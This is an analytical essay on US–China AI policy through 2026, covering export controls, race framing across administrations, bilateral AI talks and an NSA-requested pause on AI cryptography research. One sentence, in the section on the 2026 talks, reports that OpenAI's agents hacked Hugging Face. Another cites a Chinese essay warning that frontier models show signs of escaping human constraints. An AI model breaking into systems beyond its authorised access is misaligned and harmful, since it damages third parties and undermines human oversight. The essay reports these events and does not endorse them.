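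The rule helps show whether such controls need safety-minded insiders. Treasury and the NSC wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. By then, none of the four CSET alumni was in the White House, and the directorate they had worked in was gone. However, Treasury and the NSC inherited a legal framework from the 2022 rule, including its reach over foreign-made goods. American officials would therefore probably have restricted China's access to chips at some point without the CSET group, which seems to have mostly affected when and how they did it.

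In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman called China "our foremost enemy" and said the rule would help protect America's lead "in the AI race". EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump still left for Asia to meet Xi on the day the government announced the rule, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Human control of AI came up in that month's talks. The 2024 talks in Geneva also took place between two rounds of tighter export controls. The controls have damaged trust, but they have not stopped the two governments from talking about AI.

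It is too early to measure the rule's effect on Chinese AI. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Business Times article published a week after the rule took effect. If releases came a year apart but were each still as close to the American frontier as before, the average age of Moonshot's newest model would rise from three months to six, adding about three months to its gap with the frontier. The gap would grow more if Moonshot also had to train smaller models.

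Another Chinese company, Z.AI, has missed its planned November release of a model with about 3 trillion parameters. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's flagship is stalled too. But the chip rule can't explain much of a delay that had begun by the time it took effect, and data centers already serving Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. One source blamed Z.AI's delay partly on better safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic. Now that the safeguards and the rule are both in effect, it will be hard to tell how much each contributes. Z.AI has meanwhile released a model a quarter of the size and says a new design lets it match much larger ones.

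### A policy with several goals

In 2025 Toner judged that the chip export controls had never had one clear set of goals. The official record supports this, since the 2022 rule is about weapons and surveillance, while Sullivan talked about the size of the American lead. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes aims that include weakening Chinese AI and preventing China from developing its own chipmaking machines. CEPA asks whether the United States wants to slow China, compete alongside it, or be secure whatever China does.

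This vagueness probably helped the policy win support, since a general, a trade official and someone worried about extinction could each find a reason to like it. But it makes success hard to define. Someone who wants to weaken China's military should judge the controls by which chips its laboratories have, and may not mind sales to online shops, while someone who wants the largest possible lead never has a reason to stop restricting sales.

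A policy to buy time for safety would look different from both. Its designers would want to know how American companies were using the extra months, and they might offer to relax the controls in return for a safety agreement with China. Sullivan told The Wire China that strong controls on chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". Trump did negotiate over them, but for rare earths and a share of Nvidia's revenue. American companies have used their lead mostly to build more capable models, with a few exceptions such as Anthropic's six-week delay. Some of the people involved may have privately hoped to gain time for safety, but neither administration ran the policy as if that were its purpose.

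Public information is not enough to establish how much the controls added to China's determination. China was already trying to replace foreign chips in 2015, and its leaders' discussions after October 2022 are secret. A partial test would be to compare Chinese spending on chips with spending on other industries in the 2015 plan that the United States did not restrict. If chip spending rose much faster than the rest after 2022, the controls would be a likely cause, though the release of ChatGPT that November gave China another reason to want more chips.

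## The race story after the 2025 change of government

When Joe Biden's term ended on January 20, 2025, Jake Sullivan, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan left the White House, along with most of the senior officials who took AGI seriously. Their departure allows a rough test of whether race framing in Washington depended on people like them. If it did, officials should have used it less afterward.

Officials used the race story more after the change of government. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*, which opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. President Trump has since said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

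Race framing can therefore remain popular without AGI-minded officials. They might still have helped to establish it, since it could have lasted without them once it was respectable. But it was in use before they had much power. In 2017 the consulting firm Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS argued in a sponsored article in The Atlantic that the United States faced a technological contest at least as important as the space race, Transformer reports. A year later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators that if they restricted technologies such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones.

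Some safety-minded people also remained. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, kept evaluating models, and analysts at CSET and RAND kept advising the government. So the test compares a government with several such people near the top to one with few or none there, and it provides little evidence about the effect of staff lower down.

### The same race with a different finish line

Both parties talked about beating China before and after the handover. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 paper on how race framing undermines AI rules, collects several examples. In his farewell address, five days before he left office, Biden warned that AI could create new threats unless safeguards were in place, and insisted that America, not China, must lead its development. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China on AI, and the Democrat Maria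 Cantwell said, "we want to win against China". Sam Altman of OpenAI, who also testified, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

The meaning of winning the race changed under Trump. For some of Biden's officials it had meant reaching AGI first, but several of Trump's advisers did not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, winning meant the world running on American technology rather than China's. Phenomenal World (2025) describes this as a move from guarding America's advantage in chips to exporting a "stack" of chips, data storage and AI models. It attributes the change partly to American technology companies, which had earned what they could under the chip controls and wanted customers abroad.

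| | Under Biden, 2022–2024 | Under Trump, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What winning means | Reaching AGI before China | Getting the world to use American technology |
| When AGI might arrive | Perhaps soon, some senior officials thought | Not soon, several advisers thought |
| Advanced chips | Keep the best ones from China | Sell more abroad, with some limits for China |
| Safety rules at home | Developers report test results to the government | Remove rules that slow companies down |

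Sacks's version of the race is closer to the contest to adopt AI that Paul Scharre describes than to a race to AGI. But many countries can gain at once in the contest Scharre describes, while only one can have "global dominance".

The Action Plan also used the race as an argument against regulation. It called for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging states from passing their own AI laws, building data centers faster and having the government, especially the Pentagon, buy more AI. However, it kept some precautions, recommending research on how to understand and control AI systems, government testing of the most advanced models for national security risks, and screening of synthetic DNA orders by laboratories that receive federal money. Such measures protect China as well as the United States. They got into the plan after the Biden officials had left, and nobody has documented who put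 them there.

After the Biden officials left, official language became more aggressive and the government asked less of developers. This is roughly what one would expect if those officials had been tempering the race, but almost any Republican administration might have made the same changes.

### What else changed that January

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office. The change of party is therefore enough to explain the revocation, regardless of who had advised Biden.

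DeepSeek released its R1 model on the same day. Sacks said R1 had proved Trump right to rescind an order that had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. Republicans had promised the revocation months earlier, so R1 can't have been the reason for it, but it gave them a much better justification. R1 may also have influenced the Action Plan six months later. A Democratic administration would have been alarmed too, since Biden's officials had been counting on chip controls to hold China back.

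Technology companies also gained better access to the White House. According to Transformer, Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, Krishnan had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Jacob Helberg, who as a commissioner had told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI, became an under secretary of state. Trump's inauguration fund raised a record $239 million, including $1 million each from Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta.

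Comparing Trump's two terms holds party constant. Few senior officials in either term were known for worrying about AGI, yet the language became much stronger. Trump's 2019 order on AI was titled *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, a milder goal than the second term's global dominance. Something besides party and the presence of safety-minded insiders must explain the change. In those six years, AI had become far more capable and valuable, and the companies selling it had much more money to spend on politics. The Biden years may also have left Washington with a habit of discussing AI in terms of China. The comparison cannot separate these causes.

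### Companies, investors and foundations

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, is the most detailed attempt to trace who spread race framing. One of them summarized its argument in Transformer, drawing on advertisements, industry white papers, congressional testimony and companies' submissions to the government.

The summary divides the story into three periods. From 2017, technology companies used fear of China to resist regulation, and defense contractors used it to sell AI to the military. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in this period, and Scale AI won a $249 million deal in 2022. Under Biden, influence passed to people who worried about AGI. The summary names Eric Schmidt and his Special Competitive Studies Project, CSET, RAND, Open Philanthropy, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who credited the idea behind his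 "entente strategy" to a RAND draft. Since 2025, investors and companies with ties to Trump's advisers have used the same race to argue for looser rules and more exports.

Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and Transformer's editor co-wrote the paper. An outlet with these ties might prefer to blame Silicon Valley, as the article's headline does, but the article also describes the foundation's role and discloses the funding.

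There is strong evidence that companies used the argument. The day after the inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". Less than two months later, he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which opposes a Manhattan Project for AGI. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and tied China to every policy it wanted, including freedom to train on copyrighted work. Meta funded the American Edge Project, which ran television advertisements about the race. A political fund started by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million, partly to fight policies that in its view would help China gain superiority in AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret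 in Washington that attaching "the word China to anything" can get it done.

The argument that regulating AI would help China does not always decide policy. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, but he objected mainly that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a freeze on state AI laws, although supporters had called it necessary for staying ahead of China.

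Other writers divide the responsibility differently. In a review of research on the "AI cold war", He and Heeks find that state actors and policy commentators are the main drivers of the framing, because they see AI as central to national security and to a contest of ideologies. They also report critics' objection that the framing benefits technology firms and defense contractors. The AI Now Institute describes a coalition of industry and national security officials that uses the race to oppose antitrust and privacy rules and to win government support for large AI projects. The two groups are hard to separate, since people like Helberg have belonged to both.

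Some people who spread the story also had money at stake. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and invested in the chips, energy and data centers that his essay urged the country to build. The fund had reached $45 billion by the time it collapsed in July 2026, according to Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026). Someone who believed the essay would have made the same investments, so they don't show that he was insincere.

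In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory founded in the name of safety, was already citing a race with China to ask for money. But the official who doubted the claim refused to pass along an exaggeration, as the hopeful view expects insiders to do. There is no indication that this official worried about AI catastrophe, and ordinary professional skepticism may have been enough to prompt the refusal.

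### Whether China is racing to AGI

American officials have better evidence of China's aims than the US-China commission's 2024 report, which gave none for Helberg's claim. China's broadest plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, is mostly about getting factories, hospitals and other businesses to use AI, which Beijing hopes will help the economy and offset an aging population. The plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Officials at China's main economic planning agency, writing in People's Daily, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, told Transformer that the plan fits a long habit of asking what a technology can do for the Communist Party's goals within five years.

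China's five-year plan of March 2026 refers to exploring ways to develop "general artificial intelligence", but the phrase is ambiguous. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it might mean a machine that can do everything a person can, or only a model with many uses. Transformer takes the wording as a sign of modest ambitions. Because of the ambiguity, counting how often the term appears reveals little about Beijing's intentions.

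Spending is easier to compare. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. That comparison overstates the case against a race, because other Chinese developers are much richer than Zhipu. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, for cloud computing and AI over three years. The Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of financing for the AI industry over five years, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites. But American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, and much of the Chinese money will go to applications, robots and chip factories rather than to AGI.

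Chinese scientists also disagree more than American companies do about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that bigger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think real AGI would need a body to act in the physical world. A government that followed their advice would have less reason to gather all its chips in one place, and China's government has not gathered them.

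Some evidence points the other way. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials that China should occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. Chinese authorities have told leading AI specialists to avoid traveling to the United States for security reasons, which suggests they regard the specialists' knowledge as a national asset.

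Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race narrative "a fiction", at least in its stronger forms. He argues, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, that a race needs two competitors who are trying to win, and that the companies racing to AGI are mostly American and are racing each other. This describes 2025 well but is less clearly true of late 2026. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October, still thought China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but they qualified this with "yet", which leaves open that China's position could change.

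A month later Qiushi, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is a hopeful sign for anyone who wants an agreement, because it describes a danger to everyone. But it also weakens the argument that Chinese leaders don't race because they don't take superintelligence seriously. If they start to take it seriously, they might seek limits, or they might decide, as many American officials did, that their country must not come second.

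American language may influence which of these happens. Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Action Plan came out. At a meeting there, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one unnamed person's remark, reported by Sacks, but it is among the few direct pieces of evidence that race framing in Washington affects the debate in Beijing, and it fits the logic of the security dilemma.

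People in Washington who argue for cooperation with China have a similar problem. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists in the spring of 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

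### Talks with Beijing in 2026

Bessent was soon running the American side of talks with China about AI. On September 16 he said that the United States was open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. By then the administration had flatly rejected AI companies' calls to slow down, citing the race. Beijing didn't want to slow down either. The Chinese Foreign Ministry objected to the companies' calls that week and warned against "fear-mongering".

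On September 20, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that chip controls were not part of the discussion. Trump and Xi met in Washington four days later, after which the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, along with a communication channel for serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had explained what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

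The two governments also agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the whole technology. He uses the term for ordinary chatbots as well as for AI far smarter than people, so the name of the United States and China's Super Intelligence Dialogue is weak evidence that the diplomats will discuss loss of control.

Bessent announced on November 11 that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On its face, this goes well beyond the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But unlike the Lima commitment,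 the Shenzhen agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America. More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

There is no public evidence that safety-minded insiders pressed for any of this. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, were "the point guys on China". Both men work mainly on trade and finance, and the September agenda included rare earths and tariffs as well as AI. Junior staff, whose names would not normally reach reporters, may have drafted the proposal for an incident channel. But that could be true of any policy, so it isn't evidence of their influence.

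The known pressure came from outside the government. The heads of American AI companies had been asking for coordination with China on safety standards, and Bessent was on good terms with them. He had helped repair relations between Anthropic and the administration after the company fell out with the Pentagon. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which gave officials an example of what another government might mistake for an attack. The hack may also have contributed to the creation of the channel, though no one has shown that it did.

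The race continued alongside the talks, and the White House announced its new chip rule during the same weeks as the Shenzhen summit. In October Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI and ensure that America "continues to lead the World". He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it, and its members included the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This moved coordination of AI policy toward the intelligence agencies, under a president who had brought in few people known for worrying about AGI.

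### The NSA's request to pause

The most surprising case of restraint came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their AI systems were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked them to pause.

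Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused the research, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026). Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, one of them said, and Google's came to a near standstill in November. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, and whether to demand the first look at any significant finding.

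The request is hard to classify as tempering or amplifying the race. An intelligence agency slowed American AI research, which the administration had refused to do when companies proposed it. But VandeHei reports that this was partly because officials feared China might steal the work and use it to break encryption. The measures under discussion, such as clearances and secrecy, are also typical of threat logic. The United States last tried to control cryptography this strictly in the 1990s, when it sought to limit the use and export of strong encryption, and it eventually gave up.

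The pause itself also became an argument for hurrying. One of Reuters' sources said it had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. By those figures, the company had used up about two-thirds of its lead, or a quarter by CAISI's earlier estimate of eight months. Both fractions assume that a general lead in AI is also a lead in code-breaking, which nobody has established. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and thought the whole effort would fail because foreign companies could do the research instead.

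Altman, by contrast, said that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to make the decisions about it. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the security agencies are regulating AI despite the administration's public hostility to regulation.

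Neither VandeHei nor Reuters names a safety-minded insider behind the request. In VandeHei's account, the companies reported a danger that alarmed the officials responsible for protecting codes, whose job would lead them to worry about it whatever they thought about AGI. A safety-minded insider is most likely to have had some influence at CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, which also received the companies' warnings, but its staff's advice is not public.
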